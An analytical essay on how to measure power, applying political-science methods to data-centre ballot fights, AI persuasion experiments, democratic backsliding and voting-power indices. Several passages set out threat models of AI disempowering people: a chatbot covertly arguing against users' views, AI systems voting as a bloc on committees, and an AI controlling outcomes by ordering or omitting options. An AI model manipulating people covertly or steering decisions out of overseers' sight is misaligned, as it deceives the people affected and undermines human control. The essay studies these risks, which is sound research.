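In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected to studies of power that looked only at decisions, including Dahl's study of New Haven. They argued that people also exercise power when they keep awkward issues from coming up for decision, through procedures, institutions or a community's accepted values. Their idea is broader than agenda control in formal models of voting, where someone chooses which options others vote on. It implies that the 41 measures are the wrong place to start, because the industry may have had most influence on issues that never came to a vote.

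Courts ruled against putting data-centre measures to a local vote in two disputes, neither of which appears in a tally of the industry's wins and losses. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents worried about a proposed $4 billion Amazon data centre wrote stricter zoning rules and collected more than enough signatures within a week and a half, according to WYSO's *Wilmington data center ordinance can't be added to November ballot* (2026). The county board of elections rejected the proposal, and the Ohio Supreme Court upheld the rejection in September by six votes to one. The majority said the city had no authority to enact a clause allowing people to sue data centres over zoning violations. The dissenting judge argued that courts, not the board, should decide such questions, and only after a measure passes. In Frederick County, Maryland, a judge agreed with developers that the county's charter did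 not allow a referendum on a data-centre zone, as Law360's *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules* reports.

Secrecy can keep an issue off the agenda at an even earlier stage. In WWNO's *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (2026), the sociologist Eric Bonds says that he and a colleague found nondisclosure agreements in at least 25 of the 31 data-centre projects they surveyed in Virginia. Elected officials in Louisiana have signed at least 54 such agreements, though not all of them concern data centres. Officials began signing agreements for the Boyce project in December 2024, about 17 months before the state announced the deal in May 2026.

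Those who sign nondisclosure agreements say they need them. Louisiana's economic development secretary said that companies would not negotiate without them, and that they let officials bring more people into the discussions. Applied Digital's chief executive defended them by citing securities law, since an unannounced site is inside information about a listed company. But West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, secured a $10 billion data centre without such agreements and posted the contract online. So the agreements are not always necessary, although this one case does not show how many projects would go elsewhere without them.

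Bachrach and Baratz's idea is hard to test because a researcher has to find things that did not happen. In *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), Geoffrey Debnam objected that their term "nondecision" fails to distinguish covert control from a more general bias in the system. Wilmington and Boyce show why that distinction matters. In Wilmington the board and the court applied a legal rule in public, and nothing in WYSO's account suggests that Amazon was behind it. In Boyce the company asked officials for secrecy and got it. Residents in both places lost a chance to decide, but only Boyce is a clear case of one actor keeping an issue from others.

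A study of agenda control could start with every petition filed, including those that failed, and record who objected and on what grounds. It could also measure the time between the first confidential agreement and the first public notice, then compare how often residents objected in time to change the plan. Recent changes in company policy could be studied this way. Saxena, in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (2026), reports that Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI have promised to stop using nondisclosure agreements with public officials. The promises do not always cover agreements that their partners sign, so a researcher would have to check which projects became more open.

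### Wants that someone has shaped

Steven Lukes argued in his 1974 book *Power: A Radical View* that A can also exercise power over B by influencing what B wants, so that B never forms a grievance to raise. One of his main examples was Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago adopted air pollution controls in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962, and Crenson attributed much of the delay to the reputation of U.S. Steel, which dominated Gary. East Chicago gives some idea of what people in Gary might have demanded without that influence.

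Someone looking for shaped wants in the data-centre case might begin with Harwood, where three-quarters of voters turned down a greater say over large projects. The mayor and the chamber of commerce had urged them to reject it, warning of higher taxes and lost business. The campaign's leader said of the town's ballot wording that "even I would've voted no". Companies were also trying to win people over elsewhere. Mint's *Inside Big Tech's frantic race to quell the growing backlash to AI* describes a $1 billion fund that Meta announced for communities near its data centres and $80 million that OpenAI pledged to a county in Georgia. Jackson and Totoni, in *Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents* (2026), cite reports that a pro-industry group recruited social media influencers to promote data centres.

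These efforts show that companies tried to change opinion, but not whether they succeeded. Pew Research Center's *On Facebook and Instagram, Political Ads Are Increasingly Critical of Data Centers* (2026) analysed 20,751 ads that mentioned data centres. The share supporting data centres fell from 42% in January to 3% in October, while the share criticising them rose from 31% to 57%. If advertising shaped what voters wanted, it mostly pushed them towards restrictions. The ads may also have followed opinion, since candidates prefer to say what voters already think. To test whether messages changed opinion, researchers would have to survey the same residents repeatedly, starting before a project became public, and compare people who saw different messages.

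### Dahl's formula and persuasion by AI

Persuasion experiments provide the comparison that the ballot results lack, because researchers randomly assign who hears an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot shifted answers to a yes-or-no policy question by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted them by 21. In Dahl's terms, *M* was about 0.01 for covert argument and 0.21 for open argument.

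Open persuasion gives whoever uses it less than 21 times the power of covert persuasion if some people decline to take part. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot cannot force its users into a persuasive conversation, so experiments that assign people to one probably exaggerate the danger to democracy. If a share *q* of the population takes part and responds as the participants did, open persuasion moves opinion across the population by 21*q* points. That equals the covert chatbot's 1 point when *q* is about 5%. If fewer than one user in twenty would sit through an open argument, eight weeks of covert argument would move opinion more overall.

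*M* also depends on how long an effect lasts. In earlier experiments in Britain, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of a conversation's immediate effect remained a month later. If the 21-point shift faded at that rate, 8 or 9 points would be left.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The experts had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, also helped to choose the issues and were paid for their research.

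| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

These are changes in average agreement, so they are not quite Dahl's *M*, which needs a response that a person either makes or does not. Hackenburg and colleagues also report a response of that kind. Among participants who began opposed to a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% for different groups of human persuaders. The AI's advantage over the humans was 16.5 points. This is also the difference between the AI's *M* and the humans' *M*, because the share who would have changed sides without any persuasion is subtracted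 from both and cancels out.

The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half on each, while the AI wrote about 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. In Dahl's terms, the AI's power rests mainly on the means. In a town whose residents have little patience for long text messages, the same AI might have much less power than the experiment suggests.

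Dahl's *x* is something that B does, and a changed opinion may never lead to action. In a separate experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised more than three times as much money for the charity Save the Children as professional canvassers did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behaviour. These findings suggest that AI persuasion can change more than survey answers, but they come from conversations that researchers arranged. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that such effects have not appeared outside experiments, even though every campaign can now use the technology. One possible reason is that the effects of rival campaigns cancel out, so each campaign has power over voters in Dahl's sense but the election result does not change.

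The experiments also raise the question of who A is. Dahl limited power to relations among people, including groups and governments, so under his definition the covert chatbot is a means and the power belongs to whoever instructed it. This works well when a company or government directs an AI system, but it fits poorly with gradual disempowerment, where AI systems may influence people without anyone intending it. Dahl's formula does not require A to intend the result, so researchers could extend it to AI systems, but they would have to say that they had changed his definition.

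### Who decides what people would otherwise want?

*M* measures how much an influence changed someone's views. Lukes's definition requires more, because he held that power over people's wants goes against their real interests. A researcher therefore needs to know what those people would want if nobody had shaped them, and no experiment has a group of people whom nobody has shaped. Even in Velez and colleagues' control condition, a company had trained the ordinary chatbot on other people's writing, and the participants' views before the study came from parents, schools, news and friends.

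One way to define people's real wants is as what they wanted before the influence began. Under this rule, persuading someone always counts as power over them, even when they learn something true. If an Ohio voter supported a data centre in January and opposed it in October after reading its water permit, the rule would treat her change of mind as the result of power over her. Another way is to define real wants as what people would want if they were fully informed. But someone has to choose the information. A developer would include tax revenue and construction jobs, while a residents' group would include electricity bills, noise and the tax breaks given in return.

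Theorists could instead decide what people's interests are. Evidence from those people could then never refute the claim, since their contentment can always be read as a sign that someone has deceived them. A critic of the industry could say that Harwood's voters had been misled, and a supporter could say the same of voters in the other 40 places. Both could point to a campaign that tried to influence the result.

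A more promising approach is to examine how people came to change their minds. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. AI changes minds largely by supplying more information, which looks like persuasion in this sense if the information is accurate. A covert chatbot fails this test even if everything it writes is true, because its users do not know that it is arguing with them.

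Researchers could test this distinction by telling people who had used a covert chatbot what it had been doing, correcting anything false it had told them, and then asking for their views again. If people returned to their earlier opinions, the change had depended on concealment or error. If they kept their new opinions, there would be less reason to call the change a loss of control, although they might also have become attached to views they would never have formed without the deception. The result would show whether people endorse a change once they know how it came about, but not what they would want if nothing had influenced them. Gary and East Chicago suggest that researchers could test whole communities in a similar way, by looking at what people demand in a comparable place where the suspected influence is weak.

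### Two definitions made for AI

Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration as a situation in which AI allows one actor or a small group to gain enough power to "severely disempower a majority of people". The situation must also become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They define power much as Weber does, as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, including when others resist. They consider economic, political, military and epistemic power, the last meaning control over facts and knowledge.

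Because the definition requires both disempowerment and entrenchment, a company does not count as a catastrophe just for being rich. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. That is a measure of resources, and on 3 November towns across the country contested the industry's plans and won. Concentrated computing capacity therefore does not meet the definition by itself, although it might help a company meet it later.

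The definition does not say how much power is "sufficient", what counts as "severely", or how to recognise entrenchment in time. A failed attempt to reverse the situation would be good evidence, but it would come too late to prevent the harm. The definition also requires an actor who gains. If people lost influence to many interacting AI systems that no one directed, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, it would apply only if the AI systems themselves counted as a small group of actors. The definition concerns majorities, so a minority could lose all say over its own affairs without meeting it. For epistemic power, it also has Lukes's problem, because an observer has to decide whether people hold their beliefs for good reasons or because someone controls what they read.

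The AI Power Disparity Index is a proposed composite index that would track how unequally power is distributed among groups with a stake in AI, such as technology companies, academia and civil society. It follows Dahl in breaking power into its base, means, scope and degree. It also includes how much one party must give up to influence another, and how much the other would lose by refusing. This improves on counting money or chips, since a town that can turn down a data centre without losing its main source of tax revenue has more power than one that cannot.

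Dahl, however, doubted that anyone could combine such parts into one number. For example, he could make 10 students attend a Friday examination, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought no one could say who had more power without first deciding that the two relationships were comparable. Anyone using the index to compare a company's influence over a town council with a union's influence over an employer would face the same difficulty.

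An index of disparity can also miss a loss that everyone shares. Suppose companies score 80 and the public scores 40, and both scores fall by 20 because AI systems make more of the decisions. The gap is still 40, so the index would not change even though both groups had lost influence. The proposal tracks human groups and organisations rather than the power of algorithms, so it would not show where the influence had gone. It also covers only power that someone exercises over others, which leaves out people's power to do things for themselves and power that its holder never uses. The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom as non-domination treats such unused power as a threat in its own right.

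The index has no agreed indicators or weights yet. Its designers recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. This would stop a confident speaker from dominating the discussion, but the ranking could still depend on the weights chosen, as in any composite index. If resources had most of the weight, the industry would rank far above the voters who defeated it in November.

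## Measuring citizens' influence over the state

The November votes gave each town a direct say over one question. National governments settle thousands of questions that never appear on a ballot, so a claim that AI is weakening citizens' influence over the state needs other evidence. Political scientists have studied that influence by comparing laws with opinion polls, rating how democratic countries are, and examining governments that depend on oil revenue. Each approach has led to a dispute between researchers who measured influence differently and reached different conclusions.

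### Do laws follow public opinion?

Policy responsiveness is the association between public support for a policy and the chance that the government adopts it. The best-known study is *Testing Theories of American Politics*, which the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published in 2014. Gilens's team collected survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each of 1,779 questions, the team estimated support for the change among Americans at the median income and at the 90th percentile. They also recorded the positions of 43 interest groups. They scored the outcome as 1 if the change took place within four years of the survey and 0 if it did not.

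Gilens and Page then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how closely an outcome follows each of several factors. They first analyzed each group alone and then all the groups together. A coefficient of zero means that a group's support made no difference to the chance of adoption.

| Whose preferences | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with all groups included |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens (middle income) | 0.64 | 0.03 |
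| Economic elites (90th percentile) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" and get what they want mainly when richer people want it too. Several news outlets took the findings to show that the United States is an oligarchy, but Bashir (2015) points out that Gilens and Page did not draw that conclusion.

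The result depends on telling apart two groups that mostly want the same things. Support in the middle and support at the 90th percentile have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean they rise and fall together perfectly. Gilens and Page attributed part of this to survey errors that affected both groups alike, and correcting for these lowered the correlation to 0.78.

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, avoided this problem by counting wins in the same data. Majorities of the middle and the rich agreed on 1,594 questions, about 90% of the total. On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rich were more successful at getting new policies adopted. Changes that only the rich wanted were adopted 37% of the time, compared with 26% for changes that only the middle wanted.

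But a group can win without having influence. Of the middle's 87 wins, 67 were changes that the rich wanted and the government did not make. Passing anything in Washington is hard, so people who prefer things as they are, like the homeowner in Piqua who never voted, often win without doing anything. Gilens also separates a group's influence over policy from the match between what the group wants and what it gets in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, an earlier reply to the political scientist Peter Enns.

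Bashir tested the regression on artificial data in which average citizens had real influence, with a true coefficient of 0.41, and found that it still estimated the coefficient at essentially zero in more than 20% of trials. Gilens reran the code and traced most of this to the simulation. Bashir had discarded about 47,500 of some 50,000 artificial datasets, and the remaining datasets had an unusually weak link between average citizens' wishes and policy. Without that filter, and without a step that converted the outcomes to yes or no, fewer than 1% of trials gave a near-zero result. The simulation is therefore weak evidence against Gilens and Page, although Bashir's separate count of wins agrees with that of Branham and colleagues.

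### Why the poor seemed to have no influence

Enns has a stronger objection to a calculation that had seemed to confirm the 2014 result. In earlier work, Gilens had looked only at questions on which support differed between income groups by more than 10 percentage points, because policy on those questions should show which group the government follows. A reader's comment on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), which questioned Enns, gives a simple example of how selecting questions this way can mislead.

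Suppose the government gives equal weight to the views of rich and poor, so that a policy's chance of adoption is the average of the two groups' support. A policy that 30% of the poor and 70% of the rich favour has a 50% chance, and so does a policy that 70% of the poor and 30% of the rich favour. Anyone who compares only these two policies will see that the poor's support more than doubles while the chance of adoption stays the same, and may conclude that the government ignores the poor.

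Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, identifies a further distortion in the real data. Policies that the rich like more than the poor do are more likely to pass, and the poor's support for them tends to be low. High adoption rates therefore go with low support among the poor, which hides the fact that adoption rises with the poor's support within each set of policies. The same pattern exaggerates the apparent influence of the rich.

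Enns simulated 1,000 datasets in which people at the 10th and 90th income percentiles had exactly equal influence. Gilens's method typically gave coefficients of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the rich, almost the same as the 0.02 and 0.46 it gives with the real data. When Enns adjusted for this pattern, the coefficients from the real data became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the rich.

These adjusted figures do not prove that rich and poor have equal influence. When Enns simulated a government that followed only the rich, the adjusted method still showed the poor having influence, because the two groups' preferences are so similar. He concludes that the data cannot show which income group policy follows. In the same data, policies are more likely to pass when the public as a whole supports them, even after he accounts for the positions of interest groups.

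The choice of outcome also affects estimates of influence. In *The Party or the Purse?*, Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019) examined 49 Senate votes from 2001 to 2015 and asked whether senators favour their party's supporters as well as the rich. They concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the rich.

### A measure with no room to fall

Gilens and Page's coefficient for average citizens could not show that AI was reducing their influence. The coefficient is 0.03, with a margin of error that runs from about −0.13 to 0.19. If AI removed all the influence that 0.03 represents, the next estimate would still be close to zero.

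If Gilens and Page are right, average citizens get much of what they want because affluent people want it too. If Congress began to follow AI companies instead, and the companies wanted something else, average citizens could get much less of what they want while the coefficient that measures their influence stayed near zero. Researchers would notice the loss only if they also tracked how often policy matches what people want, as Branham and colleagues did.

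Enns's coefficient for the whole public is 3.11, with a standard error of 0.40, so it has room to fall. (His scale differs from Gilens and Page's, so his 3.11 can't be compared with their 0.03.) If researchers collected another 1,779 questions in the age of AI and estimated the coefficient just as precisely, it would have to fall by about 1.1, or more than a third, before they could rule out chance. The original questions came from 22 years of surveys, so the public could lose a quarter of its influence over two decades without this method detecting it.

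The data also leave out the very rich, who are central to some arguments about AI. In 2022 the 90th percentile meant a family income of just over $155,000, which Enns compares to the pay of two public-school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Gelman suggested that political influence must rise a lot between the 90th percentile and the very top. Enns agreed that influence differs, but said we cannot learn about the super-rich from a study of the 90th percentile. If power moved from ordinary citizens to a few dozen owners of AI companies, as Davidson expects, these surveys would be a poor way to detect it.

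### Election results and expert ratings

Studies of responsiveness take democratic institutions for granted. Other researchers ask whether the institutions themselves are weakening, and they disagree about what should count as evidence. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), which relies heavily on country experts' ratings, counted 42 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2023, up from 11 in 2003. It also found that more than 70% of the world's population lived in autocracies, up from 50%, according to Science News' *Is U.S. democracy in decline?*. The first figure counts countries and the second counts people, so when one very populous country becomes an autocracy, the second can rise by more than 10 percentage points while the first rises by only one country.

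In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) used indicators that require less judgment than expert ratings, such as how well incumbents do in elections. The indicators cover electoral competition, limits on the executive and media freedom, and they show little sign of a global decline in democracy over the preceding decade. Experts might see a decline because alarm in the media has made their ratings harsher, or because leaders have switched to subtler methods that the indicators miss. Little and Meng considered both explanations and could not rule out a decline that only expert judgment can detect, but argued that the existing evidence does not justify claiming one.

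Suppose a government holds its elections on time and no journalist is killed, but officials move state advertising to friendly newspapers until the critical ones shrink. An indicator that counts lethal attacks on journalists would stay at zero, while an expert on the country would lower its score for media freedom. If the expert had also spent the year reading that democracy was in decline worldwide, that reading might explain part of the lower score.

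The makers of the ratings argued that their measures cover more of what democracy means. Freedom House, an American organisation whose ratings had shown a global decline for 17 years, scores civil liberties as well as political rights, so its ratings cover more than electoral competition. The makers also responded to concerns about bias. Little and Meng had suggested that expert coders could be biased because many live in the United States and hear the same warnings. Gorokhovskaia's *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024) disputes that this explains Freedom House's results. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), V-Dem researchers describe a trade-off between covering the whole concept and limiting bias. They question whether "objective" indicators are a gold standard for checking experts, and whether there is compelling evidence that experts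 have raised their standards.

*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) uses the observable indicators to predict the scores of three prominent democracy indices. The predicted scores decline later and less than some of the original indices, and Freedom House's ratings fit recent changes in the indicators particularly badly. This narrows the dispute but does not settle it, because an index could fall faster than the indicators predict either because experts have become harsher or because autocrats are using subtler methods.

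Researchers could test whether experts' standards have changed by giving them the same written descriptions of imaginary countries every few years. If the experts gave lower scores to identical descriptions, their standards would have risen. Little and Meng (2024), in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, note that everyone in the debate agrees that democracy is declining in at least some countries. The dispute is over the global trend.

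The scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be especially hard to detect with observable indicators. In it, politicians still make the decisions, but they turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Incumbents might keep losing elections as often as before. Expert ratings could reflect the change, but the experts would also have read years of predictions that AI would undermine democracy, so a sceptic could easily attribute any fall in the ratings to those predictions.

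Event data, which record individual incidents, may be more useful here. Democratic Erosion (2024), a research brief for policymakers, recommends them for studying how democratic erosion and resistance happen in practice. A dataset on AI could record each time a public body adopted an AI system and then stopped holding public hearings or removed the right to appeal to a human official. Recording these events would take less judgment than scoring a whole country, but coders would still need a rule for deciding which events the AI system had caused.

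### States that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments listen to citizens partly because they need them. States have depended on their citizens for taxes, labour and military service, which gave rulers reasons to expand education and political rights. The paper's main evidence for what happens without that dependence is "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil. With little need to tax, these governments face less pressure to let citizens take part in politics, and they can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

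Kulveit and colleagues argue that democratic governments could become similarly independent of their voters if AI systems produced most taxable wealth. Paying everyone an income out of AI profits might make this worse, because the state would gain economic leverage over people who relied on the payments.

The statistical evidence on whether oil hinders democracy is mixed. Michael Ross's 2001 article *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities did not. Ross found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can use low taxes and patronage to reduce demands for a say in government, and they can spend more on repression. Growth based on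 oil may also fail to bring the social changes, such as wider education, that tend to lead to democracy.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), objected that countries with and without oil differ in many other ways. Some oil states were autocracies long before anyone drilled there. Reliance on oil can also result from bad government, since a country whose rulers have ruined its other industries has little else to sell. Haber and Menaldo used much longer historical records to test whether individual countries became less democratic as their reliance on resources grew. They found no such relationship, and many of their estimates suggested that resources had helped democracy.

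Haber and Menaldo's design is closer to the claim about AI because both concern how a country changes as its sources of revenue change. Their result should make us less confident that losing a tax base leads a country to stop being a democracy. It does not rule this out, because a country that was autocratic before oil and stayed autocratic would show no change in their data, even if oil money helped its rulers survive protests that would have brought down a poorer government.

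Even if Ross is right, the comparison with oil applies only partly to AI. Much of the debate about oil concerns why autocracies failed to become democratic, whereas AI revenue may arrive first in countries that already have competitive elections and independent courts. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. Many oil states also own their oil, while private companies own most leading AI systems. A government that relied on taxes from five AI companies would have good reason to listen to their owners, so the result might be closer to rule by a few rich people than to a state that needs nobody.

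In one respect, evidence from oil states may understate the danger from AI. These states still need human police, soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace many of these people as well. Oil states cannot show what happens when a government needs neither its citizens' money nor their labour.

The studies by Ross and by Haber and Menaldo also measure how democratic a country's institutions are, but a country could keep its rating while its laws moved away from public opinion. A more useful test for AI would track the share of government revenue that comes from ordinary people's pay and spending, and check whether laws follow public opinion less closely in countries where that share falls.

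### A test for influence over legislation

Researchers could test the claim "AI reduces citizens' influence over legislation" in the US state legislatures, which work in broadly similar ways and are unlikely to adopt AI at the same speed. They would first need to specify the size of the effect, for example that citizens' influence over new laws falls by half within four years of a legislature's staff starting to use AI to draft or analyse most bills.

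| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Whose influence? | All adult residents of the state, counted equally |
| Over what? | Whether a bill becomes law, for a random sample of all the bills that members introduce |
| Shown by which indicator? | The gap between the passage rate of bills that most residents support and the passage rate of bills that most oppose |
| Against which baseline? | The gap in the four years before adoption, and the change over the same period in legislatures that make little use of AI |
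| What result would count against it? | The gap shrinks no more where staff use AI than elsewhere, with a margin of error small enough to exclude a halving |

The test treats residents as one group because Enns showed how hard it is to separate the influence of income groups. Gilens's data cover only the proposals that pollsters asked about, and a commenter on Gelman's post suspects that no policy reaches the national agenda unless some of the richest 1% support it. The test reduces this selection problem by sampling randomly from all bills, including those that die in committee, but it still misses ideas that never become bills.

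Researchers should survey residents as soon as a legislator introduces a bill. By the time of the vote, a campaign or an AI chatbot might have moved public opinion towards what legislators already intended to do. A later survey could then show close agreement between the public and the law even though citizens had not influenced it.

Bashir's figures from Gilens's data give a rough idea of how large the gap might be. Changes took place 47% of the time when at least 80% of middle-income people favoured them, and 23% of the time when neither middle-income nor affluent people favoured them, a gap of 24 points. If state legislatures started with that gap and the claim were true, the gap would shrink by 12 points more where staff use AI than elsewhere. Suppose it fell to 22 points in the legislatures that use AI and to 21 in the others. With about 5,500 bills, divided evenly between the two kinds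 of legislature, the two periods, and popular and unpopular bills, the estimated effect would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. That would rule out a 12-point effect and refute the claim.

A real study would need more bills, because bills from one state tend to resemble each other. To rule out a smaller fall of a tenth, or 2.4 points, researchers would need roughly 25 times as many bills and a survey question on each. No affordable study could refute the vague claim that AI reduces citizens' influence "somewhat".

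Laws can match public opinion by coincidence, as Gilens says about average citizens, and someone who still believed the claim might use this to explain the result. But coincidental matches would also have occurred before the legislatures adopted AI, so they would cancel out in the comparison unless AI had changed how often legislators and residents happen to agree.

A better objection is that AI could also affect the comparison states. If lobbyists everywhere used AI to outargue ordinary residents, citizens might lose the same amount of influence in all fifty states, and the comparison would show no difference. The test can therefore refute only the claim about AI inside legislatures. To study how lobbyists' use of AI affects citizens' influence, researchers would need states where lobbyists used it little. Without such states, they could only compare each state with its own past and try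 to rule out other causes of any decline.

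## Formal measures of power

Testing a claim about legislatures would take thousands of bills and a survey question on each. Formal measures can be calculated from much less data, because they start from the rules of a decision or from a model of what a person's actions can bring about. Some count the groups that can settle a decision and calculate how often one member makes the difference. Others measure how many futures a person can still choose between. These measures give exact answers to questions such as how much power people lose when two AI systems join a committee, but the answer depends on the formula.

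### Decisive coalitions

Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, uses a company with three shareholders to show that votes are a poor guide to power. The shareholders hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes, and a proposal passes with a simple majority. Any two of them can pass a proposal and none can pass one alone, so under this rule they are equally powerful, even though the largest shareholder has more than three times as many votes as the smallest.

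A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. It is minimal if it would stop being decisive as soon as any one member left. The shareholders' decisive coalitions are the three pairs and all three together, but only the pairs are minimal.

The Penrose-Banzhaf index measures a voter's power as the share of possible situations in which that vote decides the result. With *n* voters, the others can vote yes or no in 2ⁿ⁻¹ different combinations, so the index is:

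power of voter *i* = (combinations of the other votes in which *i* decides the result) ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

Lionel Penrose proposed this measure in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. In a committee of five that decides by majority, each member faces 2⁴ = 16 combinations of the other four votes. A member's vote decides the result only when the others split two against two, which happens in 6 of the 16. Each member's index is therefore 6/16, or 0.375.

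The index also separates power from luck. Napel shows that if every combination of votes is equally likely, the chance that the result matches a voter's wishes is one half plus half the voter's index. A member of the committee gets their way 68.75% of the time, while someone with no vote does so half the time, by luck.

### AI systems on the committee

The RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) applies the idea of decisive coalitions to AI. It proposes measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. It also describes three ways people could lose influence. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power. In AI agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

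The five-person committee shows how the three routes affect different measures.

| Committee | Seats in the smallest decisive coalition | Fewest humans in such a coalition | Index of each human member | Index of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 3 | 3 | 0.375 | None |
| Two seats abolished, three humans left | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | None |
| Two seats pass to AI systems that vote independently | 3 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 each |
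| Two seats pass to AI systems that always vote together | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 for the pair |
| Five humans, with an AI drafting every option | 3 | 3 | 0.375 | 0 |

When the committee loses two seats, each remaining member becomes more powerful, because a single vote is more likely to decide the outcome among three people than among five. Average power rises from 0.375 to 0.5 if it is taken over the remaining members, but falls to 0.3 if it is taken over the original five, because two of them now have no power. Whether average power rises or falls therefore depends on whose power the claim concerns.

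If two AI systems take over two of the seats and vote independently, the index of each remaining human is unchanged, because it depends only on a member's role under the rules and not on who or what fills the other seats. The composition of the minimal coalitions does change, since one human and two AI systems can now form a majority, which previously required at least three humans.

If the AI systems always vote together, they behave like one member with two votes. The pair decides the result unless all three humans agree, which is in 6 of the 8 combinations of human votes, so its index is 0.75. A human decides only when the pair is on one side and both other humans are on the other, which happens in 2 of the 8 combinations of the other votes. Each human has lost a third of their power, but their chance of getting their way has fallen only from 68.75% to 62.5%. A survey asking members how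 often decisions went as they wished might easily miss the change.

A limit on AI's share of votes would not necessarily limit its power. The pair in the table has 40% of the votes but half of the power, measured as its share of the total of all four indices. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) discusses limiting AI agents to a fixed fraction of total voting power in decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members typically vote with digital tokens recorded on a blockchain. No such organisation currently enforces a limit like this. A limit of 40% of the votes would allow the arrangement in the table. Moon and Boudreaux suggest requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as the military and critical infrastructure. Requiring one human would also allow the arrangement, but requiring two would not.

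The humans could respond by forming a bloc. If they settled each question among themselves by majority and then all voted the same way, they would win every vote. Each human's index would rise to 0.5 and the pair's would fall to zero. *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) compares such alliances to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves the group worse off. In this committee, the members' indices total 1.875 when all five vote independently and 1.5 once either bloc forms.

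### Power over the agenda

The last row of the table shows the main limitation of all these numbers. If an AI drafts every option but has no vote, its index is zero and the humans' scores stay the same.

An AI that only decides the order of voting could still control the result. Suppose the committee must choose between housing, a park and a clinic for an empty site. Two members prefer housing, then the park, then the clinic. Two prefer the park, then the clinic, then housing. The fifth prefers the clinic, then housing, then the park. Housing beats the park by three votes to two, the park beats the clinic by four to one, and the clinic beats housing by three to two.

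The committee votes between two plans, then puts the winner against the third. If members vote for the plan they prefer each time, the plan that enters last always wins. An AI that sets the order can get housing by starting with the park against the clinic, or get the clinic by starting with housing against the park. The humans cast every vote, and each has an index of 0.375 in both rounds. They could sometimes stop the AI from getting its plan by voting tactically, but only if they know the order in advance and can guess what the others want.

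Leaving out an option gives the AI still more control. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux points out that people wouldn't know about the options an AI had excluded. Researchers could check for this by asking human staff to prepare a separate list of options for a random sample of decisions, then counting how often the committee chose an option that the AI had left out.

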